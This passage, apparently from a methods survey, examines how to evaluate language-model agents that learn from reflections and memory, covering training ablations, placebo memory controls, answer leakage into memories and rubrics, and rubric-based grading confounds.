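Leaving the rules out of the prompt can make training look especially valuable. Shi, Chen and colleagues use a game called FrozenLake, in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into a hole. The prompt doesn't explain that the letters A, B, C and D stand for the agent, the goal, a hole and safe ground. The researchers deliberately left this out to study learning through trial and error. Someone deciding whether to train an agent would also want to know how the untrained model scores when its prompt explains the four letters.

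A baseline can also lack part of the training. Before its main training, PATS gives the model a supervised warm-up on demonstrations with notes in the prompt, which teaches it to read the notes. The plain GRPO baseline apparently had no warm-up. The table combines results from the main comparison and the ablations (tests with one component removed) to cover all four combinations of warm-up and practice notes. Every agent in it was tested without notes.

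| Warm-up | Notes during practice | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.9 | 57.6 |
| No | Yes | 47.9 | 73.1 |
| Yes | No | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 80.7 | 78.4 |

PATS beat plain GRPO by 20.8 points on WebShop and 12.9 points on ALFWorld. When both agents had the warm-up, its lead was only 4.7 points on WebShop and 7.1 on ALFWorld. With notes but no warm-up, the ALFWorld agent scored 20 points below plain GRPO. The warm-up had little immediate effect on the ALFWorld score, but the agent then learned much faster from practice. To measure what the notes contributed, an evaluator therefore has to give both agents the same warm-up.

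### Training on reflections alone

Light and colleagues designed Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning (ROFT) so that only the weights could carry a lesson forward. For each update, the agent makes 64 attempts at software tasks, and the same model writes four reflections on each attempt. It writes them after reading the task, a shortened record of the attempt, the submitted code and the test results. Training then minimises

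$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{(h,y)}\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid h, y_{<j}),$$

where $h$ is the material the model read, $y$ is one reflection on it, $y_j$ is the reflection's $j$-th token, $y_{<j}$ is the text before that token, and $T$ is the number of reflection tokens in the batch. The agent's actions are part of $h$, so the model reads them but does not learn to reproduce them.

The training set had 767 software issues, each of which the untrained model had solved in one or two of three tries. The next table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified.

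| Training | Updates | Issues solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 221 | 44.2% |
| ROFT | 10 | 245 | 49.0% |
| ROFT | 20 | 246 | 49.2% |
| ROFT without the final test results | 20 | 246 | 49.2% |
| ROFT with reflections by the untrained model | 20 | 237 | 47.4% |
| ROFT with attempts and reflections by the untrained model | 20 | 240 | 48.0% |
| ROFT with two reflections per attempt | 10 | 239 | 47.8% |
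| ROFT with eight reflections per attempt | 10 | 231 | 46.2% |
| GRPO | 40 | 240 | 48.0% |
| GRPO | 90 | 230 | 46.0% |

The main gain is 25 issues, or five points. If each score comes from one run, a simple 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to +11 points. Both models attempted the same issues, so pairing their results by issue would probably narrow the interval. Every version of ROFT beat the untrained model, which is encouraging, but they were all compared with the same baseline, so an unlucky baseline run would inflate every gain.

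The evidence that ROFT beats GRPO is weaker. ROFT solved six more issues, but it was tested after 20 updates and GRPO after 40. ROFT's reward on its training tasks peaked near update 18 and had fallen from 0.563 to 0.483 by update 40, so the choice of checkpoint could matter. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, both methods had 20 updates, and ROFT solved 294 issues to GRPO's 279. This result also favors ROFT, but a gap of 15 issues in 500 could easily arise by chance. The evaluator can avoid doubts about the checkpoint by choosing it on separate validation tasks or fixing the number of updates in advance.

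The paper also gives two scores for ROFT on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 issues. The score is 26.8% in the abstract but 29.0% in the results section. The untrained model scored 23.9%, so the gain is either 2.9 or 5.1 points. The higher score is more likely to be correct because it matches an appendix's count of 212 solved issues, but the size of the gain is unsettled until the researchers correct one of the figures.

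Light and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model on single issues. On two issues that the untrained model had failed in all of 64 attempts, the copies succeeded in 1.75% and 3.29% of attempts after 40 updates. These rates are too low to show much by themselves, because a model with a true success rate of 4.6% would still fail 64 times in a row about once in 20 trials. A third issue gives clearer evidence, as success rose from 2 of 64 attempts (3.1%) to 12.0%. But each copy practised on the issue it was tested on, and its reflections drew on that issue's test results. Reflections can evidently carry a solution into the weights, just as a reflection on the mug task could carry the location of the lamp. Held-out tests like SWE-bench Verified are needed to show whether they carry general lessons.

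Some evidence suggests that ROFT changes the right actions. GPT-6 Astra labelled each step in 254 attempts by the untrained model as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain. After ten ROFT updates, the model had become more likely to produce 32.4% of the correct steps and 21.2% of the incorrect ones. Under GRPO, the figures were 44.1% and 45.3%. Nobody audited the labels, but both methods were compared using the same ones.

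### Is the gain due to the reflections?

A training gain shows that the new weights do better, but training on reflections also adds practice, text and sometimes expert demonstrations. Experiential Reinforcement Learning (ERL) shows how much these additions can matter. Its agent retries each failed task with a reflection in the prompt, and useful reflections can carry over to later tasks during training. At test time, the model gets only the original task prompt.

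Shi, Chen and colleagues removed two parts of this procedure, one at a time. In one version, reflections no longer carried over between tasks. In the other, the agent still retried, but instead of a reflection it read the record of its first attempt and a general instruction to improve. The table gives average rewards in the final test on HotpotQA and two grid games, Sokoban and FrozenLake.

| Model and task | Ordinary RL | Full ERL | No carry-over between tasks | Retry without a reflection |
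|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

On Sokoban, the full method improved Qwen3-4B by 0.81 over ordinary reinforcement learning. Retrying without a written reflection accounts for 0.53 of that, and the reflection adds 0.28. On FrozenLake, retrying without a reflection did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the full method's advantage disappeared when reflections did not carry over between tasks. Written reflections helped in all six comparisons, but the amount varied widely, and each grid game had only 100 test puzzles.

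The table has no score for the untrained model, so it compares training methods but doesn't measure the gain from training. There is also no version trained without the supervised step on successful retries, which is meant to move the benefit of reflection into the weights. Reinforcement learning on the retries might have achieved much of that by itself. On HotpotQA, the instructions for writing reflections list answers outside the required box as a failure to prevent, so part of the improvement there could come from better formatting.

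When Light and colleagues adapted ERL to software tasks, Qwen3.5-4B reached 45.6% on SWE-bench Verified, only 1.4 points above the untrained model. Their adaptation trained only on reflections and retries that led to success, so it does not replicate ERL exactly. Still, the large gains on small puzzles did not carry over to real software issues.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* starts from expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the untrained model proposes other actions, and the harness carries them out to show what happens. The model then explains why the expert's action was better and trains on the explanation and the expert's action together. The method uses no memory bank, and its test prompt has the same format as the one for plain imitation.

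Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.0% on ALFWorld untrained, 80.5% after imitation training, and 85.2% when the training also included reflections. Imitation alone accounts for 55.5 points of the 60.2-point gain and reflections add 4.7, so crediting the whole gain to reflection would make its benefit look about 13 times as large as it was. On WebShop, the model scored 0.0% untrained, 47.3% with imitation alone, and 58.2% with both.

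Even the smaller difference could come from the extra actions the model tried rather than from its explanations of them. Another version tests this by training the model first to predict the result of each action and then to imitate the expert, without reflections. It scored 85.9% on ALFWorld, slightly above the version with reflections. Across eight benchmarks and three models, reflection scored higher in 13 comparisons and prediction in nine, with two ties. Reflection's clearest advantage was in travel planning, where it scored 3.9 to 9.5 points higher. The results support learning from the consequences of actions, but they favour using written reflections to do so only on some tasks.

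### Controls on the training data

To find out whether the reflections caused a gain, an evaluator can retrain the original model on altered data and run the same no-memory test. Each control in the table rules out one possible explanation.

| Control | What the model trains on | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | The actions in the same trajectories, without reflections | Whether reflections add anything to practice |
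| Own successes | The agent's successful attempts | Whether reflecting is better than repeating what worked |
| Equal amounts | The same number of attempts, updates or training tokens | Whether the gain comes from more training |
| Shuffled reflections | Each trajectory with a reflection on a different one | Whether a reflection has to fit the attempt |
| Shuffled outcomes | Reflections written after reading a random pass or fail | Whether the model has to know if it succeeded |
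| Explanations without evidence | Reasons for the right action, written without seeing what other actions led to | Whether the reflection has to draw on experience |

In experiments by Light and colleagues, training on actions alone took Qwen3.5-4B to 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Without that control, a reader would probably attribute the whole rise from 44.2% to 49.2% to reflection.

Matching the amounts of training data is difficult because trajectories are much longer than reflections. In one batch that Light and colleagues measured, 64 trajectories contained 1,085,552 tokens written by the agent, or about 17,000 each, while the 255 reflections on them averaged 840 tokens. With equal numbers of examples, the actions-only model would train on about 20 times as many tokens, but matching the number of tokens instead would mean it saw far fewer attempts. An evaluator who cannot run both versions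 should at least report all the counts.

Shuffled reflections keep the vocabulary, length and style of the real ones. If they helped almost as much, the model would be gaining from practice at writing about code, and the particular lessons would matter little. The ROFT version without final test results is a milder form of the shuffled-outcomes control, and it solved the same number of issues as the standard version. But the model could still read the results of tests it had run itself, so it often had good evidence of whether its code worked.

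Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.5% on ALFWorld and 47.3% on WebShop when trained by plain imitation. When it trained on reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, it scored 74.2% and 25.0%. Reflections based on observed results raised both scores above imitation. Training on plausible explanations can therefore lower performance, and it seems to matter whether they are based on real outcomes.

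A test that needs fewer resources keeps all the reflections and changes how much each part counts in the loss. Light and colleagues doubled the weight of tokens that stated a correction to the attempt. After one update, 54.4% of the model's attempts at 64 training problems succeeded, compared with 50.6% under equal weights. The difference is less than two standard errors, and the problems were not held out. The result suggests that corrections are a useful part of a reflection, but a larger test is needed to confirm this.

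### Output length before and after training

The no-memory test should also record how much each model writes, since extra output can raise a score. In the PATS experiments, untrained Qwen2.5-7B processed an average of 34,796 tokens per ALFWorld task, counting prompts and responses, while the trained agent processed 10,455. Much of this drop probably comes from the higher success rate, because an agent that succeeds can stop early, while one that fails may continue to the 50-step limit. Reporting steps per task and tokens per step, separately for solved and unsolved tasks, shows whether the agent has also become more concise.

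For ROFT, Light and colleagues compare the attempt lengths of two trained versions with each other, but not with those of the untrained model. Other figures in the paper allow a rough comparison. The untrained model averaged 56 turns in the 254 attempts with labelled steps, and the ROFT agent averaged 47 turns around its tenth update. The two sets of attempts covered different mixtures of problems, but the figures do not suggest that ROFT improved results by making the agent work longer.

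Shorter attempts can also succeed less often. When Light and colleagues shortened attempts by asking for reflections on more direct solutions, the success rate over the same stretch of training was 58.4%, compared with 61.6% with the standard reflections. With 320 attempts per version, this difference could be due to chance, but reporting only the tokens saved would leave it out.

If the trained model writes more, the evaluator can ask the untrained model to reason for longer too. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* includes this test. Longer reasoning raised untrained Llama 3.1 8B from 25.0% to 28.4% on ALFWorld, far below the trained models' scores. The same instruction lowered the imitation-trained model from 80.5% to 25.8%, because it had learned to act without writing out its reasons. Forcing two models to write equally long answers can sharply lower one model's score, so the evaluator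 should also report each model's score at its natural answer length.

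## Testing whether the content of the memory is what helps

A memory gain, such as ReasoningBank's on WebArena, does not show that the lessons themselves helped. Attaching a memory also makes the prompt longer, adds a heading such as "lessons from past tasks", and may lead the model to plan and check its work. Any of these could raise the score even if the lessons were useless.

To find out, an evaluator can add a third test with a placebo memory, which has the same form as the real memory but lacks its useful content. If $S(0,p)$ is the score of the original weights with the placebo, the memory gain splits into two parts:

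$$M = [S(0,p) - S(0,0)] + [S(0,1) - S(0,p)].$$

The first bracket is the effect of having a memory of that form, and the second is the effect of its content. In the NAVER Labs study, memory raised untrained Ministral's score on hard ALFWorld tasks by 44.3 points. The mismatched bank, which works much like a placebo, accounts for 8.7 of those points, so the other 35.6 depended on relevant trajectories. The same bank helped the adapter trained with retrieved examples but not the plain adapter, so the evaluator should run the placebo test on both sets of weights.

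### Five placebo memories

The table shows an invented note for a household agent and five placebo versions of it. Every version keeps the heading "Lesson from an earlier task".

| Version | Text under the heading | What the real note rules out by scoring higher |
|---|---|---|
| Real note | To cool food, pick it up, take it to the fridge, cool it, then carry it to the table. | |
| Empty slot | (nothing) | The heading alone produced the gain |
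| Filler characters | %%% &&& %%% &&& %%% | A longer prompt produced the gain |
| Irrelevant item | To read a book at night, find it, take it to a lamp, then turn the lamp on. | Any sensible advice would have helped |
| Shuffled steps | To cool food, carry it to the table, cool it, take it to the fridge, then pick it up. | The right words would have helped in any order |
| Corrupted detail | To cool food, pick it up, take it to the microwave, cool it, then carry it to the table. | Advice on the right topic would have helped even if wrong |

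The evaluator should change the content of the notes after retrieval but keep their number, position and length in tokens the same. If an irrelevant note replaces the original, it should still be advice. If it only states a fact, the agent may do worse just because it has lost a reminder to be careful.

Shuffling can leave some of the content correct. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026), agents kept records of how useful other agents had been, and the shuffled control moved these records to different agents. After the shuffle, 47 of the 144 records about agents that held useful evidence still pointed to an agent that held it. A control like this understates the effect of content, so the evaluator should count how much correct information remains.

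A placebo can also do harm. An agent that follows the shuffled note would try to put food on the table before picking it up. The design therefore still needs the memory-off test. If the agent scores lower with the placebo than with memory off, part of the gap between real and placebo memory is damage caused by the placebo.

In some systems, extra text by itself does not help. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave three coding agents a passage about dumplings, sunny weather and a sleeping cat in place of lessons from earlier repository tasks. The agents solved between 0.7 and 3.4 percentage points fewer tasks than with memory off, and all three intervals included zero. The passage differed in length from the real lessons, so this control does not fully rule out an effect of longer prompts. Content also mattered for the phone-operating agents in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (Wu, Ding and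 Huang, 2026). Random notes lowered their success rate by 1.6 points, and shuffled notes left it within 1.1 points of the rate without notes.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a memory about houseplants to check whether merely having a memory changes which news outlets six models cite. None of the five outcomes changed detectably across the six models together. An average of zero can hide differences between models, and one model did cite right-leaning outlets 20 points more often (unadjusted p = .022). But with six models and five outcomes, one or two of the 30 comparisons would fall below .05 by chance.

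### Altered trajectories and altered summaries

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026, at the machine-learning conference ICML), Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran placebo tests on four memory systems, using 13 models with frozen weights. ExpeL has a fixed bank of trajectories and written insights, and ReasoningBank stores only written lessons. Dynamic Cheatsheet retrieves past answers and updates a list of tips as it works, while G-Memory gives a team of agents a shared memory. The tests covered nine environments: four question-answering sets, two sets of mathematics problems, ALFWorld, WebShop and WebArena.

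The researchers call an agent faithful to its experience if changing the experience changes the agent's behaviour. They emptied, shuffled or replaced the trajectories. They also emptied, corrupted or replaced the summaries, or filled them with meaningless characters. In other tests, they removed each kind of memory along with its heading. The table gives success rates in percent, or exact-match accuracy for 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that take several facts to answer.

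| System and model | Environment | Change to the memory | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | Irrelevant trajectories in place of those supplied in advance | 78.4 | 47.8 |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | Agents' own trajectories emptied | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| G-Memory, Qwen3-235B | ALFWorld | Filler in place of summaries | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| G-Memory, GPT-5.2 | ALFWorld | Agents' own trajectories shuffled | 75.4 | 47.0 |
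| ExpeL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HotpotQA | Any change to summaries | 53 | 47 to 56 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Any change to trajectories | 62 | 63 to 65 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Any change to summaries | 62 | 63 to 65 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | Any change to trajectories | 48 | 43 to 47 |
| ExpeL, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue | Any change to summaries | 48 | 44 to 47 |

Qwen3-235B solved 41 fewer of ALFWorld's 134 tasks when given irrelevant trajectories, but only one fewer when filler replaced every summary. ExpeL showed the same contrast with six Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models solved more tasks but were not clearly more sensitive to changes in the summaries, even though each model had written its own.

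The large drops show that the agents read the trajectories, but the size of the drops probably overstates how much the originals helped. In the paper's example of a shuffled trajectory, the statement that the answer is correct comes first and the searches come last. In its example of an irrelevant trajectory, the question is about a birthplace, but the agent looks up two mathematicians and the answer is "yes". An agent that imitated either one could do worse than an agent with no example. Removing the trajectories avoids this problem, and it also lowered scores substantially on most tasks. But ExpeL uses retrieved trajectories as the worked examples in its prompt, so removing them may take away guidance on how to write an action along with the lessons.

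The most surprising result comes from ReasoningBank, which stores no trajectories that could overshadow the written lessons. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of WebArena tasks, but corrupting them, replacing them with irrelevant statements or filling the space with symbols made little difference and sometimes raised success slightly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gain may come from the presence or style of a block of text. Altering the lessons had similarly weak effects with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

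### Three explanations for the weak response to summaries

Zhao and colleagues suggest that many summaries are too vague or do not fit the current task. They examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them. With the two Qwen3 models, the lessons had distracted the agent from its goal in 61% to 87% of these failures, depending on the model and website. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 19% to 45%, and the agent more often trusted a wrong assumption or stopped checking too early. The analysis covers only tasks where memory appeared to hurt, and some of these would probably have failed in a repeat run without the lessons, because the agent's choices were partly random.

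Another possibility is that the model gives summaries little weight. The researchers estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output using gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would change the output. Summaries had consistently low scores, trajectories had moderate ones, and the record of the current attempt had the most influence in the model's later layers. But the researchers took these measurements only at the point just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had shaped the plan ten steps earlier, its effect would by then be part of the record of the current attempt. The score for an emptied summary also rose in the early layers, so a high score does not mean that a summary contained useful content.

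The model may also be able to do the task from existing knowledge, without memory. This would explain why altering either kind of memory had little effect on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. But the comparison includes no score without any memory, so it does not show whether memory helped on these sets. Each set also had only 100 questions, too few to detect a change of a few points. Existing knowledge cannot fully explain the ReasoningBank result, because removing the lessons lowered the score there.

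### Does a steady score mean that the agent ignored the note?

A score that does not drop when the memory is corrupted is weak evidence that the agent ignored the content. In the paper's example, the corruption replaces a few words with error markers but leaves readable advice to "perform a lookup for the exact name", which an agent could still follow. A sharper test would reverse the advice, as in the microwave note above, and check whether the agent makes the mistake that following the altered note would cause.

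Filler contains no advice, so if an agent does as well with filler as with real lessons, the lessons gave no net benefit on those tasks. They may still have changed many actions, or fixed some tasks and broken as many others. In one failure that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent is asked about the refund for an order cancelled in 2022. It recalls a lesson against opening an order's details when the total is visible, follows it, and fails. Without the lesson, the agent opens an order and gives an answer that the evaluation accepts. That answer may have been wrong, because another example in the paper dates the same order to May 2023, but the agent clearly did not ignore the lesson.

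A test can also miss an effect because few of its tasks need the memory. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) tested memories on questions answerable from them, on matched control questions and on random ones. Adding the memory made no difference in 84.8% of 1,157 comparisons. But it helped in 36.0% of cases on the answerable questions, raising accuracy from 11.5% to 46.0%, and in only 6.8% of cases on the matched controls. The researchers also planted a unique code in the memory, within a prompt of about 27,000 tokens, and the model recovered it in all 22 trials. This is a useful check before interpreting a null result, although a model that can find a code may still fail to apply advice.

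Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and treat any change in behaviour as proof that the agent used a fact. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) altered the stored memories of robot-control models. Replacing a memory with one containing a different fact changed 14.2% of outcomes, but a replacement containing the same fact changed 13.1%, and a tiny numerical change to the memory changed 11.9%. Almost all of the sensitivity was therefore unrelated to the fact. For a text agent, repeating the unaltered run and rewording the note without changing its meaning would give similar baselines.

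An evaluator can also keep the note and change the situation. *MemHarness* (2026) includes a procedure for changing one fact in an ALFWorld observation so that a retrieved memory no longer applies. If the food in the example above were already cold, an agent that understood the note would skip the fridge.

### Replaying one decision

A score for a whole task mixes the effects of many notes and many decisions. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, restore an environment to the same moment twice and let the same model act with and without one memory item. The items come from the agent's interaction history, such as an earlier observation or a failed action. The credit for item $m$ is

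$$\Delta_m(C) = V(C \cup \{m\}) - V(C),$$

where $C$ is the set of other items in the prompt and $V$ is the expected reward from that moment on.

Of 1,041 such comparisons from 45 ALFWorld tasks, 86.9% showed no measurable change. Memory mattered more when the agent had to recover from a failure, with an average credit of 0.176, compared with 0.029 otherwise. Credit had almost no correlation (−0.011) with the similarity between an item and the current situation, which many systems use to choose what to retrieve.

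A useful item can receive zero credit. If two notes contain the same necessary fact, removing either one changes nothing because the other remains. Guo and colleagues therefore vary which other items are in the prompt. Removing a note also shortens the prompt and shifts the surrounding text, so the measured difference still includes effects of length and position. Replacing the note with a placebo of equal length would avoid most of these effects.

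### Branching a run at the moment of retrieval

Some agents decide for themselves when to retrieve from memory. *Ask Only When Needed* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains such an agent by branching its runs. When the agent retrieves from memory, the harness later replays the same steps up to that point, blocks the retrieval, and lets the agent continue with an ordinary action. Because the two branches share a history, comparing them tests the effect of that one retrieval.

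The researchers compare the branches using

$$\Delta = (R_{\text{ret}} - R_{\text{no}}) + \lambda\,\frac{T_{\text{no}} - T_{\text{ret}}}{\max(T_{\text{no}}, 1)},$$

where $R$ is the total reward from the environment, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\lambda$ sets how much speed counts. The agent receives a bonus of 0.5 if $\Delta$ is positive and a penalty of 0.5 if it is negative. If both branches succeed, but one takes 12 steps with retrieval and the other takes 18 without, $\Delta = \lambda/3$ and the retrieval earns the full bonus. The bonus therefore does not always mean that retrieval made the task solvable.

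On ScienceWorld, a version of the agent trained with the reward from paired branches solved 70.5% of tasks in an average of 17 rounds, while a version trained without it solved 65.0% and took 27 rounds. Comparing the branches seems to provide a useful training signal, but it is a noisy measurement of any single retrieval. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that one pair of branches does not give an unbiased estimate. The method also needs an environment that the harness can restore exactly, which rules out many live websites. The harness blocks only one retrieval, so the second branch keeps any notes already in its prompt and may look up the same thing a few steps later.

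A third branch with placebo text would show whether the content of the retrieved notes mattered. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses this design for agents that save notes to files before the harness clears their context. It splits each run into versions with the real notes, blank notes, and notes of equal length from another task in the same environment. Average success fell by 14.1 points with blank notes and by 11.5 points with another task's notes, so most of the benefit came from the content. Because the real notes record progress on the current task, the result may not apply to general lessons from earlier tasks.

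### Rewarding retrieval by the difference it makes

Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExpHarness*, leave the acting model frozen and train a small model that controls retrieval. For each training task, the acting model tries once with retrieved notes and once without any. The reward is

$$r = (s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}) + \eta\, s_{\text{with}},$$

where $s$ is the task score and $\eta$ is a weight of zero or more. If a task simply succeeds or fails, the reward is $1+\eta$ when the agent succeeds only with notes, $-1$ when it succeeds only without them, $\eta$ when it succeeds both ways, and zero when it fails both ways.

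The harness also uses this reward to update a usefulness rating for every note it retrieved. If $\eta$ is above zero, a note that the harness retrieves only on easy tasks will earn a good rating even if it never helps. All the notes in one prompt receive the same reward, so a useless note can also gain credit from a useful one beside it. Feng and colleagues say that the reward is not a pure estimate of the gain from retrieval and that the ratings do not measure what each note caused. An evaluator who wants to measure the gain from retrieval should report $s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}}$ separately.

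Even that difference includes the effect of a changed prompt. On ALFWorld tasks in unseen rooms, Qwen3-32B solved 35.8% without memory and 75.4% with ExpHarness. It solved 47.0% with ReAct, which has the model alternate reasoning and actions but uses no notes from earlier tasks. Changing the prompt alone can therefore add 11 points on this test, and a placebo would show how much of ExpHarness's 40-point gain came from its notes.

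### Comparing relevant and random notes by information gain

Notes can influence what a model writes even when its score stays the same. In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents*, Shen, Zha and colleagues (2026) measure this by information gain, the amount by which a context $c$ reduces uncertainty about the model's output $Y$ on a problem $x$:

$$I(c) = H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid x, c).$$

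Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which the researchers estimate from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. On mathematics problems, retrieved lessons averaged an information gain of 172.2, compared with 97.2 for randomly chosen lessons, and scored higher than the random ones 76% of the time.

The random lessons act as a placebo, and they produced 56% as much information gain as the relevant ones. The relevant lessons produced a gain of 172.2 over an empty prompt, but only 75.0 of that came from choosing lessons for relevance. Without the random lessons for comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from relevance. The other 97.2 may not all be an effect of format, because some of the random lessons may have held mathematical advice useful on many problems.

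A misleading note could make a model confidently wrong and still score well on information gain, which does not measure whether the answer is right. The entropy of a whole answer also tends to grow with its length (Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91), so a note could have a high information gain merely because it makes the model write less. The evaluator should also report accuracy and output length for both the relevant and random notes.

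### What an evaluator may claim after each control

The table applies only if each difference is larger than the variation between repeated runs. To show that the memory's content helps, the agent must also score higher with the real memory than with memory off. Otherwise, the real memory's advantage over the placebo could come entirely from the placebo hurting performance.

| Result | What the evaluator may claim | What remains open |
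|---|---|---|
| Real memory beats no memory | Attaching the memory helps | Whether its content matters |
| It also beats an empty slot and filler of equal length | The gain needs meaningful text | Whether any sensible advice would do |
| It also beats irrelevant advice of equal length | Relevant content helps | Which parts of the content matter |
| It also beats shuffled steps | The order of the steps matters | Whether each detail matters |
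| It also beats a version with one wrong detail | That detail matters | Whether other details matter |
| Real memory and placebo score the same, and the agent can recover a planted code | The test found no net benefit from the content | Whether the content changed actions, or helped some tasks and hurt others |
| Replaying a decision with a note beats replaying it with a placebo | The note's content helped at that moment | Whether the memory helps on average |

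## Keeping test answers out of memories, rubrics and examples

A note can beat every placebo because it contains the answer to the test. The reflection on the mug task would do so if the test used the same room, since it gives the lamp's location. An agent trained in other rooms can't know where the lamp is, so comparing it with an agent that has the note would unfairly favor memory.

Information can leak into the prompt in several ways:

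- The memory bank holds the test task, or a near copy with the names changed.
- The harness adds true outcomes to the memory while the test is running.
- The agent reads the rubric that the grader will use.
- A stronger model wrote the notes, so they contain its knowledge as well as the agent's experience.
- Developers chose the worked examples after looking at failures on the test.

A company may reasonably want its agent to read a stronger model's notes or learn from each day's results. But if a test allows this, the memory method gets information that the training method does not, and the difference between their gains no longer shows which method makes better use of experience.

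### Rubrics as rewards, graders and guidance

A rubric can supply a training reward, guide the agent in its prompt, or set the final score. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace how rubrics spread from evaluation into training and then into standards that agents develop for themselves. When the rubric used to train or guide an agent also grades it, a higher score may only mean that the agent has learned the grader's criteria.

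*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software that grades text one criterion at a time. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B reviewed ten scientific papers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the reviews against ten yes-or-no criteria. The researchers varied only the reviewer's written instructions, called a skill. The reviewer scored 0.17 out of 1 with no skill, 0.47 with a vague one-line skill, and 0.82 with a skill prepared by an expert. The software then listed the criteria that reviews written with the vague skill had failed, and Gemini 3 Flash used the list to rewrite that skill. After one revision, the score was 0.85.

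The same criteria were used to guide the revision and to score the result, apparently on the same ten papers. The experiment shows that a stronger model can write instructions that help a weaker one satisfy a known rubric, but not that an editor with other standards would prefer the new reviews. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the skill is "tightly coupled to both rubric and model".

When GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of reviews, the revision raised the score from 0.58 to 0.74, less than half the gain under Gemini. The expert's skill now scored higher than the revised one, at 0.78, but with only ten papers, neither grader's ranking of the two is strong evidence. Because both models used the same ten criteria, adding the second could reveal a skill that suited how the first model grades, but not one that suited only those criteria.

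*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics in all three ways and reports separate tests. It trains two adapters on one base model, one to answer health questions and one to write rubrics for the answers. The generated rubrics supply the reward for the answers. Part of the rubric writer's reward depends on how closely its rubrics match the expert rubrics that come with the training questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench questions, Qwen3-4B earned 36.6% of the available points after training, up from 22.5%. This is a training gain, because the test prompt contained only the question, with no rubric.

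In a separate test, a base model, Qwen3-4B, read the generated rubrics as guidance. It scored 22.5% without a rubric, 27.9% with rubrics from the trained writer, and 26.3% in the "vanilla" condition, which apparently used rubrics from the untrained writer. If so, most of the gain came from having any rubric to read, and training the writer added only about 1.6 points. Each experiment ran once, so a difference that small could be chance.

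The trained writer never saw the test rubrics, but it had learned which criteria HealthBench's rubrics tend to include. When Ding and colleagues trained a writer without the expert rubrics, its guidance led to a score of 24.7%, below the vanilla condition. The first writer's small benefit may therefore have come from knowing the grading scheme.

In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) use rubrics only in training. Their agents train on ALFWorld, WebShop and database tasks. A judge model labels each attempt with behaviours from a fixed list, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating a failed action. Descriptions of the good behaviours provide the context for context distillation. Descriptions of bad behaviours appear only in some training prompts, as warnings. At test time, the agent gets the original prompt and the environment determines whether it succeeded. Qwen2.5-3B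 averaged 54.2% across the three environments with this method, compared with 48.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Neither a rubric in the prompt nor a rubric-based grader can explain that lead. Help from a stronger model might explain some of it, because the list of behaviours draws partly on successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, which ordinary reinforcement learning never used. A simpler distillation method with the same list reached 51.4%, so access to the list cannot account for RISED's 2.8-point lead over that method, although RISED also generated twice as many attempts to choose from. To measure what the agent learned from its own experience, an evaluator could rebuild the list from the agent's attempts alone.

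The table gives the claims that each combination of uses can support.

| Use of the rubric | What a higher score can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and grader | The agent can follow criteria that it reads | Whether the answers are better by other standards |
| Reward and grader, with new tasks and no rubric in the prompt | The weights now produce answers that meet such criteria | Whether the answers are better by other standards |
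| Reward or distillation, with success judged by the environment | Training improved the agent's results | Whether the rubric brought in a stronger model's knowledge |
| Guidance, with unseen criteria as the grader | The guidance improved more than the listed points | Whether training could have done the same |

### Grading with criteria the agent has not seen

To separate better work from compliance with a list, an evaluator can write more criteria than the agent needs and randomly divide them. Half go into the guidance, and the other half stay hidden until grading. The evaluator then tests the agent with and without guidance and calculates

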